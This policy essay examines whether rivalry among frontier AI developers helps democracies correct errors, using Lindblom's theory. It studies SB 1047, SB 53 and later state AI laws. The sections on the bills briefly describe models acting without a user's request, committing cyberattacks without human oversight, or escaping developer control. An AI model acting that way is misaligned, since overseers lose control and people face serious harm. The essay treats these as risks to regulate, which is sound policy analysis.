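# Whether Rivalry Among Frontier AI Developers Restores Mutual Adjustment

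## Mutual adjustment, the position of business, and the question about AI developers

In political science, partisan mutual adjustment is the process by which many groups can make policy without a central coordinator, each pursuing its own aims and adapting to the others. Charles Lindblom (1917–2018), a political economist at Yale University, developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s to explain how democracies manage tolerably well when nobody understands the whole of any large problem. He argued that officials make mistakes all the time, and that the groups harmed by a mistake push until somebody fixes it. In the 1970s he came to doubt his theory because he thought business held a position in the process that no other group could match, which weakened the correction of errors.

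The companies that build the most capable AI systems disagree publicly about regulation, whether to let anyone download their models, military contracts, and how fast to develop the technology. Lindblom's early work suggests that such disputes could benefit a democracy because they set well-informed and well-funded parties against one another, but his later work gives reasons to expect little benefit.

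### Small steps and many watchdogs

*The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (Lindblom, 1959) describes two ways an administrator might set policy on inflation. The first is to list every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, rank them, rate every conceivable policy (even abolishing all prices) against the list, and choose the best. Lindblom thought no one could do this. The second, which administrators use in practice, is to pick a simple goal such as steady prices, trade it off against a few others, and compare a handful of policies that differ only slightly from the current one. This method, called incrementalism, makes policy in small steps that officials can revise when errors appear.

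Acquisition Talk's *Policy is not made once and for all* (2020) reproduces a passage in which Lindblom argued that small steps guard against lasting mistakes, partly because officials have learned from similar past steps roughly what to expect. No single step has to settle the matter, so officials need not make large changes whose results no one can predict. Each new step also tests the predictions behind the previous one, and if a step turns out badly, officials can often correct it sooner than they could a grand reform.

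The obvious weakness is how much the administrator ignores. Lindblom replied that agencies divide the labour, with one caring a great deal about what another neglects. Marketing Variety's *Relevance as Well as Realism* (2012) reposts the part of the essay where he claimed that in the United States "almost every interest has its watchdog". A watchdog can get damage repaired afterwards, or anticipate and prevent it. Lindblom did not say that every watchdog was strong enough, and he admitted that one agency might destroy something of value before another could save it.

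Lindblom's *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961) describes three ways a group can act when its policy affects others. It may pursue the policy regardless and leave the others to adapt as best they can. It may avoid anything that would hurt another group or provoke retaliation. Or it may try to influence the others through argument, threats, promises, obstruction or alliances. His book *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965) developed this into a general theory. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Lindblom*, such coordination doesn't require a coordinator, a dominant common purpose or a complete set of rules, and people do it daily when they step around one another on a pavement.

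Pluralists, the political scientists who saw democracy as bargaining among groups, asked whether such bargaining keeps power from concentrating. Lindblom said in 1961 that he was asking instead whether it helps a society choose sensibly. The difference matters for AI because a few very powerful companies could leave power concentrated and still help to catch mistakes.

### How a neglected group forces a revision

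In Lindblom's example, the President and some advisers agree on a much larger highway programme to strengthen national defence, relieve congestion and promote economic development. They give no thought to the balance of funds among the states, traffic deaths, the profits of existing toll roads, the destruction of homes and parks, or church attendance.

One example is the homes that Lindblom lists but does not discuss further. Planners route a highway through a neighbourhood because the line is short and the land is cheap. They count the price of the land but not what the residents lose. The residents discover this omission before any analyst does, when they receive notices to leave. They need not understand the highway programme or share its aims. They go to a newspaper, the city council, and a member of Congress whose vote the roads department needs for next year's money. The member tells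 the department that the vote depends on another route. The department still cares about congestion and not the neighbourhood, but it moves the next section of road because losing the vote would be worse. The policy changes without any agreement about values, though too late to save the houses that contractors have already demolished.

Other groups in Lindblom's version respond at different times. Toll-road authorities object while the bill is before Congress and settle for modifications. Churchmen respond only years later, when they notice that too many people are out driving on Sunday. They may never connect falling attendance with the highway programme, but Lindblom thinks they do not have to, since they can fight the trend without knowing its cause.

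This account of mutual adjustment assumes four conditions. There are many participants, so someone cares about whatever the planners forgot. Their interests also differ, which numbers alone don't guarantee. Lindblom notes that decision-makers often agree out of shared ideology, prejudice "or even common ignorance", when they all miss the issue that might have divided them. The residents have the power to be heard, in this case through a vote that the department needs. Finally, the officials can reverse the step because the next section of road has not been built.

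Lindblom thought that groups speaking for a small minority of citizens could still produce a satisfactory balance, provided that the minority's values, and how strongly its members held them, roughly matched those of the wider public that cared about policy at all. A few participants may therefore be enough if they are representative, but that condition is hard for a few companies in a single industry to meet.

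Later scholars have most strongly criticised Lindblom's assumptions that steps can be reversed and that values are shared. *Assessing incrementalism* (2011) examines five assumptions behind the theory and finds that two hold up well. It also finds that research on path dependency (the tendency of early choices to lock in later ones) has challenged another, and that globalisation and culture wars have made it untenable to assume a national setting with broad agreement on values. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, thinks Lindblom's attack on comprehensive planning still holds up, but that his alternative has nearly disappeared as a single strategy, though its separate rules of thumb thrive in many fields. Social choice theorists, who study how individual preferences combine into a collective decision, object that bargaining and voting over several options need not reach a stable outcome. Lindblom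 had answered in 1961 that mutual adjustment ties the groups' decisions together whether or not it tends towards an equilibrium, and this seems sufficient for catching errors.

### Why governments defer to business

Lindblom and his Yale colleague Robert Dahl took back part of the theory in 1976. In a passage quoted in *Goodbye to Pluralism?* (Pierson, 2015), they wrote that they had been wrong to think businessmen played the same role as other interest groups, because the role of business was different in kind and much more powerful. Lindblom made the full case a year later in *Politics and Markets*.

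Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* follows Lindblom's argument closely. In a market economy, private managers decide where to build, which technology to use and how to organise the work, but voters hold the government responsible for jobs, prices and growth. The government can forbid a firm to do something, but it cannot order the firm to invest, so it has to offer inducements such as tax breaks, subsidies, roads or lenient rules. An official who understands this will defer to business and, in Lindblom's words, "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so". This is the privileged position of business. Firms also have ordinary political advantages, since they have more money than other groups, an existing staff and organisation, and managers who are on speaking terms with ministers before they ask for anything.

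The theory does not require business to win every time. Blokland gives the example of the car factory that Tesla opened in Brandenburg, Germany, in March 2022. Ministers courted Elon Musk, Tesla's head, who also leads the AI developer SpaceXAI, and the company built the plant under provisional permits. But environmental tests and appeals by civil society organisations delayed the final permit, and production started months after the planned date of July 2021.

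In his 1982 article "The Market as Prison", Lindblom described how politicians can defer to business even when it does no lobbying. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, illustrates this with the minimum wage. If a government doubled the minimum wage overnight, employers would dismiss workers, and investors would take their capital abroad. Nobody would have to organise this as a punishment, because each manager would be reacting to higher costs. Politicians can foresee this, so no party proposes it. Lindblom saw no easy way out, since no democracy had ever arisen without a market system.

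This has a fairly drastic effect on mutual adjustment. Under the early theory, a new group would form to defend any interest that policy neglected for long enough. According to *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, by Social Science Works, Lindblom unequivocally rejected this idea in his later work. A new group may well form, but it then faces an opponent with far greater resources and a government that depends on that opponent's investment.

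Firms often fight each other, but Lindblom could still treat business as one group because he separated grand issues from secondary ones. Firms sell different things to different people, so they fight openly over secondary issues such as a steel tariff, which helps steelmakers and hurts car manufacturers. Both industries still accept that managers should be free to decide what to build, that private owners should keep their property, and that ministers should consult industry before they act. Business tends to agree on these grand issues, and it benefits most when they never come up. Blokland's list of them includes private enterprise itself, the autonomy of corporations, the distribution of income and wealth, and the close cooperation between business and government. The later theory therefore predicts a good deal of open conflict among firms, so such conflict alone is not evidence against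 it.

### What the critics said

The officers of the oil company Mobil paid for an advertisement in the *New York Times* attacking the arguments of *Politics and Markets*, according to a 1978 review in The New York Review of Books. Robert Hessen edited a volume of criticism of the book in 1981, and Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 4161* (2023) reproduces part of the introduction. Hessen accuses Lindblom of caring about democracy but not liberty, and argues that if all decisions belong to politics, it hardly matters whether the dictator is one man or a majority of the voters. This is a fair warning about some possible remedies, but it does not fit Lindblom very well, since he rejected central planning throughout his career and looked for mixtures of market and public control. It also does not weaken his description of business power.

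Lindblom's remedy looks weak. He proposed that government could buy out the business veto by guaranteeing firms their profits in return for control over their decisions, as he thought it already did with arms manufacturers. McNaugher (1980), in *Business and Bureaucracy*, agrees that the US Defense Department can control its contractors and often does. But many of those contractors have nobody else to sell to. Firms with other customers would ask much more for their autonomy, and McNaugher recalls that when the Atomic Energy Commission offered assured profits for building experimental nuclear plants, only a few firms accepted, without much enthusiasm. If anything, this supports Lindblom's diagnosis, because the government has to court a firm that can name such a price.

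The evidence is a more serious problem, because political scientists have mostly failed to find that money has influence, as Pierson concedes. Campaign contributions do not seem to systematically sway votes in Congress. Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) found "virtually no linkage" between a lobbying group's resources and the outcome. Smith (2000), who studied the US Chamber of Commerce, found that business was not especially likely to win even when it was united. But the imbalance in resources has grown. For every dollar that unions and groups such as consumer and environmental organisations spent on lobbying, corporations and trade associations spent 22 dollars in 1998 and 34 dollars by the mid-2010s.

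Pierson replies that researchers have looked in the wrong places. Smith counted issues that had reached the political agenda, and such a count would miss both the power to keep issues off the agenda and deference by officials whom nobody has lobbied. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, compared Lindblom's picture to Catch-22 because democracy suffers when business gets its way and the economy suffers when it does not. If the theory can count both results in its favour, it needs some third result that would count against it. One candidate would be a government that regularly imposed heavy costs on an industry, despite opposition from the whole industry, while investment held up.

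Anderson (1978), in *The Political Economy of Charles E. Lindblom*, points out that the privileged power of corporations is logically distinct from Lindblom's complaint that the corporation fits oddly into democratic theory, so one can accept the privilege while doubting the complaint. The privilege also varies in degree. In 1977 Lindblom believed that business was slowly losing ground to government, but Blokland observes that this trend reversed sharply soon afterwards. For AI, the useful version of the theory is the modest claim that governments have a standing reason to defer to large investors and that firms tend to agree about whatever they all depend on.

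### AI developers and slow harm

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and the leading Chinese firms include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. They differ in how they earn money, whom they sell to, and whether they release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. They are unusual participants in mutual adjustment because they are few, rich and expert, and because they all want to deploy AI widely, though they are at odds over many other things.

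Some of the errors they might expose are sudden and visible, as when a model helps an attacker break into a hospital's computers. The people harmed can complain and point to a cause. Slow societal harm builds up over years without one clear incident. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues (2025), describes perhaps the gravest version. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because of votes, laws and consumer choice, and partly because these institutions need people. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants. If AI comes to do most of this work better and more cheaply, each replacement will make sense to whoever carries it out, but it will also remove a reason for the institution to look after people. Losses of influence in one area cause losses in others, as when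 companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to shape the law. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone intending it, and by the end people may be unable to win their influence back.

This argument describes mechanisms and does not measure any loss so far. It depends heavily on whether ownership and the vote would still give people control once their labour no longer mattered. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, though, it is hard to think of a problem that Lindblom's process would handle worse. His churchmen could act years late, without knowing that highways had caused their trouble, because they still had their pulpits. People who lose economic and political influence also lose the means to protest that loss.

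### Three answers

The case that rivalry corrects errors starts with rivals' expertise. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer's safety tests are any good, or whether a proposed rule is as unworkable as the industry claims. A rival can, and it gains by speaking up when a competitor cuts corners. Its motive may be money, but Lindblom considered partisanship an asset because a party with narrow interests notices what others overlook. Rivalry can also break the business veto. A legislator who hears from an entire industry that a rule will drive investment away has good reason to drop the rule. Once one large developer announces that it can live with the rule, that warning becomes much less persuasive, and poorly funded consumer groups or unions gain a wealthy ally. By Lindblom's reasoning, there need not be many developers, so long as together they voice the public's main concerns.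 A firm that hopes to sell a less harmful product might even criticize harm that develops slowly.

Someone who thinks rivalry is too narrow can accept nearly all of this and reply that it holds only for secondary issues. Developers may disagree about who pays when a model causes damage, which customers to refuse, and whether models should be open or closed. But they all have the same stake in whether to deploy at all, how quickly, and who should decide. Lindblom's remark about common ignorance applies well here, because five companies that make the same errors judge little better than one. The public's concerns are also much broader than those of AI firms. Dissatisfied customers can switch developers, but a translator whose trade is disappearing because of all of them has no developer to turn to, and neither does a citizen whose government needs citizens less.

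The most pessimistic answer is that rivalry makes matters worse. The market, which Lindblom called a prison, constrains firms as well as governments. A developer that pauses to find out how its last model affected people risks losing customers, staff and investors to one that does not, a situation that economists have modelled as a race. New models then follow each other more quickly, which leaves injured groups less of the time to notice and respond that made small steps safe. Each company may take only a small step beyond its competitors while the industry as a whole makes a large change that nobody chose. Public disputes between developers may also do damage. Lindblom argued that business makes its power look legitimate partly by participating enthusiastically in democratic politics. A dispute between two companies can dominate hearings and newspapers and pass for a public debate, and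 the money that both sides spend on it makes it more expensive for everybody else to be heard.

These answers could each be right about different disputes, which is a reason to go through the disputes one at a time. If rivalry corrects errors, quarrels between developers should bring out facts that outsiders lacked and lead to changes that help people outside the industry. If it is too narrow, such changes should be confined to secondary issues. If it does harm, the quarrels should tend to end in faster deployment or weaker rules. Five questions help to tell these patterns apart:

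1. Were the positions independent of commercial interest? Lindblom's partisans are all self-interested, so a profitable opinion can still be useful. But if every developer's stance follows from what it sells, the range of opinion can be no wider than the range of business models. A position that costs its holder something is better evidence of independent judgement.
2. Did the dispute reach whether and how fast to deploy? This is the nearest thing in AI to one of Lindblom's grand issues, and open disagreement about it among developers would count against the view that they quarrel only over lesser matters.
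3. Did it bring out new information? To surface an error is to make a harm or mistake known to people who can act on it and would otherwise have missed it. An accusation that nobody can check does not do this, and neither does a complaint that critics outside the industry had already made.
4. Did it change the outcome? The change may be in a law, a product or a release date. The comparison is with what would probably have happened anyway, since a developer can be on the winning side without having made the difference.
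5. Who was absent? Somebody usually bears a cost without having a seat in the argument. A company may speak for such people for a while, when its interests happen to run alongside theirs, and stop when they diverge.

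## California's SB 1047, 2024

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The leading American developers disagreed about the bill in writing. Anthropic sent legislators a detailed list of the changes it wanted, so one can compare its requests with the bill that passed.

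### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million, or who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model (training it further on new data). According to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, no existing model had reached $100 million.

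Before training, the bill required a developer to protect the model against theft, make sure it could promptly shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it would use, and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or something comparably grave.

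The bill gave the developer 72 hours to tell the state's attorney general if someone stole the model, or if the model acted without a user's request in a way that made such harm more likely. Employees could report an unreasonable risk to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner even if their employer had broken no law. The attorney general could sue for damages. A first violation that caused harm could also bring a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later ones up to 30 per cent. The bill also required cloud companies to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

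### Where the companies stood

Meta objected first, in a five-page letter that its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, sent to Wiener in June. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes the letter, in which Sherman wrote that no benchmarks existed for the kind of safety testing the bill required, and that the bill placed unrealistic obligations on companies that release open models. Google told legislators that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

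OpenAI (2024) publicly opposed the bill on 21 August, a week before the Assembly voted. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the aim of safe development but argued that weapons risks are a national security matter, on which federal agencies have the expertise. He wrote that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. This was nearly right, since Kwon objected to enforcement by state bodies but asked for no change in developers' duties. He did not say whether OpenAI would accept the same duties in a federal law. The blog post *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* notes that OpenAI was then backing another California bill, which would have required companies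 to label AI-generated content. The two positions were somewhat convenient for OpenAI but compatible, because Kwon's letter left room for state laws on deepfakes.

Anthropic bargained over the bill. On 23 July it told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all its proposed changes (Anthropic, 2024). It accepted what it called the "safety core", which was that frontier developers should have a safety protocol, be honest about it, and have a reason to make it work. But it wanted the state to rely on deterrence instead of enforcing particular precautions in advance. Each company would choose its own precautions, and a company whose poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic thought this fair because a developer can in principle train a model to refuse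 to help a terrorist, whereas a laptop manufacturer can't prevent one from using its product.

Legislators adopted many of these changes in August. On the day OpenAI declared its opposition, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). He thought companies like his could manage the compliance burden.

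Observers still disagree about whether Amodei's letter supported the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) counted Anthropic among the bill's supporters, and Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) described its support as cautious. But Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the letter was not an endorsement, and others have called the company neutral. Someone who thinks a bill is only slightly better than nothing may sensibly prefer a veto and a better bill the next year. When Anthropic endorsed the successor bill, SB 53, in 2025, it criticised the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". The letter seems closer to a favourable assessment than to a request, since Amodei never asked Newsom to sign SB 1047.

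On 26 August, Elon Musk, who owned xAI, wrote that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. He gave as his reason that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, and he didn't mention any of the bill's provisions. Some opponents suspected him of wanting to hurt a state he had moved companies out of, although xAI was still there. Another critic thought the bill would hurt xAI, which had caught up with its competitors partly by using open models.

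Commercial interest explains part of this pattern. Meta gave away its Llama models and could not control what strangers did with them, so liability for misuse threatened it more than most developers. Anthropic already had a safety protocol, so a law requiring one would have burdened it little while forcing slower companies to catch up. But OpenAI and Google had similar protocols and opposed the bill anyway, so business models alone do not explain the companies' positions. Anthropic also took some risk. An opponent called for a boycott after Amodei's letter, and Garry Tan, head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, warned that Anthropic's customers would notice.

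### The August amendments

Wiener announced the main amendments on 15 August. Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, quotes him as saying he believed he had addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry". A week earlier, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which work on open-source software and AI, had asked him to protect open-source developers.

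Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives the sponsors' reason for each change. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) compares the opponents' complaints with the bill's wording. It finds that two of the best-known complaints, about perjury and about guaranteeing safety, rested on misreadings, but that the shutdown clause had been unclear.

| Change | Who wanted it, and why | Effect |
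|---|---|---|
| Fines only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic: nobody knows the best precautions yet, so the state might enforce the wrong ones | Reduced a burden and weakened the bill |
| No new Frontier Model Division; an existing agency takes over its main powers | Anthropic: the Division would have vague powers and no experience of building models | Reduced a burden |
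| "Reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance" | Caltech researchers: nobody can guarantee that a model is safe | Answered a misreading; probably less rigour but more legal certainty |
| Civil penalties in place of perjury | Y Combinator and over 130 startup founders: developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Anthropic: criminal penalties are inessential | Answered a misreading, since perjury requires a deliberate lie |
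| Specific tests on record before release, no longer before training | Anthropic: developers cannot list every test before a training run that lasts months | Corrected a fault |
| Permanent $10 million threshold for fine-tuning | Anthropic: smaller companies need a predictable limit. Calvin: it protects open-source developers | Corrected a fault |
| Shutdown duty only for models under the developer's control | Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and other defenders of open models: nobody can switch off a model that strangers have downloaded | Corrected unclear wording |
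| Redacted protocols and audit reports open to the public | Anthropic: companies should publish protocols instead of filing them with the Division | Gave outsiders more information |
| No uniform price schedule for computing power and models | Anthropic, startups and larger companies: it might distort markets and has little to do with catastrophes | Reduced a burden unrelated to safety |
| Contractors may use the developer's own channel for whistleblowers | Anthropic: the rules could reach even food vendors | Reduced a burden |

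The first change weakened the bill most. Brookings attributes it to Anthropic and thinks it significantly reduced the bill's protection, because the attorney general could no longer sue over careless practices until harm had occurred or was imminent. This slightly overstates the change, since the final text still let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction against a careless developer before any harm, though not for a fine. Amodei complained about the injunction power in his letter.

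Amodei described the amended bill as halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* compares the bill with Anthropic's list of requests and estimates that the company got at least 75 per cent of what it wanted, weighted by importance. Legislators refused to drop the identity checks on cloud customers, which Anthropic thought duplicated federal rules. They also kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although Anthropic had asked for 15 days, and a general clause covering other grave harms.

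Anthropic also persuaded legislators to add a list of factors for courts to consider in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. In the final wording, one factor was how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of developers with comparably powerful models. This would have made competitors' practices part of the legal standard, so one company's stricter precautions could have counted against a laxer rival in court. But if every developer had neglected the same precaution, each could have cited the others in its defense.

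### What only a developer could have known

Lawyers or lobbyists who had never trained a model could have made most of the arguments. They could see that the shutdown clause was badly worded, that the new agency's powers were vague, or that Congress might be a better place to regulate weapons risks. Nothing in Kwon's letter depends on OpenAI's experience. Sherman's point about missing benchmarks was technical, but academics outside the companies also knew that testing methods were immature.

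Anthropic did contribute some practical knowledge. It had spent months drafting its own protocol, with its chief executive involved, and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the protocol to a product launch. This was a good reason not to fix the details in law. The company also explained why it couldn't specify reproducible tests before training, and warned that the bill could be read as forbidding outside testers from examining a model until someone had already tested it. The final bill exempted use of a model for training and reasonable evaluation.

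Anthropic said its experience of deployment showed that a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would distract the people dealing with them. That may well be true, but outsiders could not check it, and a longer deadline would suit any developer.

The most useful information was probably Anthropic's evidence that companies could afford to comply. By July it had applied its protocol to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable for any company that could afford to train a covered model. This experience made it hard to believe opponents who were calling parts of the bill "industry-killing". Anthropic agreed with Meta that the science of testing was young, but concluded that companies should experiment under the threat of liability.

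### Employees, trade groups and academics

The whistleblower rules had a different origin. In June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google published a letter calling for better protection, arguing that existing law mainly covers illegal acts while many AI risks are not yet illegal. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of the bill by quoting the letter, then recommended broader protections. According to The Markup, Google, Meta and Microsoft hardly mentioned these rules in their long letters to legislators. Anthropic was friendlier to the bill than any other developer except Musk's, but it feared that broader rules would lead to leaks of trade secrets. It asked legislators to narrow the rules to false statements and breaches of a company's own protocol, and they mostly refused.

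Two people who had resigned from OpenAI responded to its opposition the day after Kwon's letter. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that developers had already promised to do most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. They added that OpenAI had also threatened to leave Europe over the EU's AI Act but had stayed. They quoted Amodei's letter against OpenAI, though they disliked some of Anthropic's amendments. They also alleged that GPT-4 was deployed in India in violation of OpenAI's safety procedures. Daniel Kokotajlo told The Markup that Microsoft had given an early version to a few thousand users there in 2022 without approval, and that the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it. The allegation, which had appeared in the press in June, came from former staff rather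 than from competitors, who had strong reason to publicise such a lapse.

On 9 September a larger group of current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) counts about 120 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the head of legal at xAI. The signatories wrote that the most powerful models might soon give people access to biological weapons or enable attacks on critical infrastructure, and that companies could feasibly test for such dangers and guard against them. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* puts the total at 113, of whom 37 worked for companies that opposed the bill. These 37 had expertise that outsiders lack and publicly contradicted their employers, which is fairly good evidence of independent judgement. Their support for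 the bill also shows that a company's official position can hide disagreement among its employees.

The trade groups still opposed the bill after the amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that included the National Venture Capital Association and TechNet, a technology lobby. In CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), the coalition told legislators that no amount of clarification could repair the bill. On 6 September CalChamber (2024) asked Newsom for a veto and warned that the bill would drive investment and tax revenue elsewhere. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a second coalition called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. This objection is weak because the bill was meant to prevent the first case. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with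 investments in AI, had predicted that the bill would hinder innovation.

Academics were just as divided. Hinton and fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and a group that included the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called it a solid step while admitting that it did not address every risk. Against the bill, CalChamber (2024) cited a computer scientist's critical article in *Fortune* and a letter from researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, predicted that foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. Three of the six leading open models were already Chinese by the measure he had helped devise. The academics addressed the survival of open research more fully than the companies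 did, but many academics had a stake in access to free models.

### The veto

Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for refusing to sign the bill. First, he argued that regulating models by their cost and computing power could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Second, he objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a risky setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

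Newsom explicitly rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He also rejected OpenAI's central argument, that California had no role in regulating national security risks from AI. His complaint about size was close to one in CalChamber's letter, in which the group called the threshold both too broad and too narrow, but the resemblance does not prove that the letter influenced him.

The complaint about small models would justify a wider law at least as well as a veto. The cost threshold was there to protect small companies. According to Brookings, legislators added it because computing power gets cheaper, so a limit on computing power alone would eventually cover startups. Lowering the threshold to include smaller models would have given startups a much better reason to complain.

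Lindblom would have recognised the pressure on Newsom. Kwon and the trade groups warned that companies might leave, and Newsom began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. But it is difficult to show that this pressure decided the veto. Several prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi and the mayor of San Francisco, also opposed the bill. Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days, which he said addressed specific, known risks. He may have been willing to regulate particular uses of AI but hesitant to regulate its development, or he may simply have thought this bill was badly designed.

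### What the split changed

The disagreement among developers changed the bill's text far more than its outcome. Some of the amendments would probably have happened without Anthropic, since other people had asked for changes to the perjury and fine-tuning provisions, and Wiener had already told startup founders he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division. The limit on fines can be credited to Anthropic more confidently than any other change.

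Wiener's concessions largely failed to win over opponents. Members of Congress told the Assembly's Speaker on 19 August, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), that the amendments had improved the bill but that substantial problems remained. The Senate had passed the original by 32 votes to 1 in May, before any developer had spoken well of it, so the bill could clearly pass there without their support. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records votes of 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate for the final version. Support from Anthropic and Musk did not prevent the veto. The bill may have made the idea of such a law more respectable, and Newsom signed the less demanding SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, but SB 1047 never took effect.

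None of the companies questioned whether to keep deploying more powerful models, or how fast. Amodei warned that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years, and Anthropic wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk. Yet Anthropic asked the state to let developers choose their own precautions and to intervene before harm occurred only in cases of dishonesty, failure to adopt and follow a protocol, or imminent catastrophe. The bill came closest to addressing deployment in its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the limit on fines made that ban harder to enforce. Musk was building frontier models himself, and even Saunders and Kokotajlo ended by hoping that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence safely.

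The bill did not cover slow harm, since its definition of critical harm required mass casualties, huge damage or something similar. According to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, supporters outside the industry included labour unions, more than 180 artists, the National Organization for Women and a parents' group. Many of them had reason to worry about what AI would do to jobs or to children, but the bill would have protected them only against catastrophes. The nine-member board overseeing the rules would have had seats for the AI industry, the open-source community, academics, and experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. A Senate committee could have filled two of the nine seats as it liked, and none were reserved for workers or consumers.

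## State AI laws, federal preemption and election spending since 2025

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Scott Wiener turned their June 2025 report into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. New York and Illinois followed with their own laws, and by December 2026 a stricter bill was pending in Massachusetts. Anthropic supported more of this legislation than OpenAI did, but the two companies agreed about the Illinois law. In 2026 Anthropic also drafted a federal bill that would have overridden state laws it had backed.

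| Law or bill | Outside check on developers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None required | For | Critical before passage | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | None required | Welcomed the final version | Welcomed the final version | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly audit | For | For | Enacted |
| Massachusetts, Senate amendment | Yearly audit, and an evaluation of the models every 120 days | For | Against | Passed the Senate; in talks with the House |

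### SB 53

SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 did. Legislative staff called it a "very light-touch approach" in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with every new model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had unsuccessfully requested for SB 1047, and tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

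The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The law sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a company could comply by publishing lax rules for itself and following them.

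Legislators narrowed the bill several times to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. Instead of publishing risk assessments for models they use only internally, companies must now send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. This last change seems the most harmful for catching errors, because a developer's strongest model may be unreleased, and neither rivals nor the public will see its assessment.

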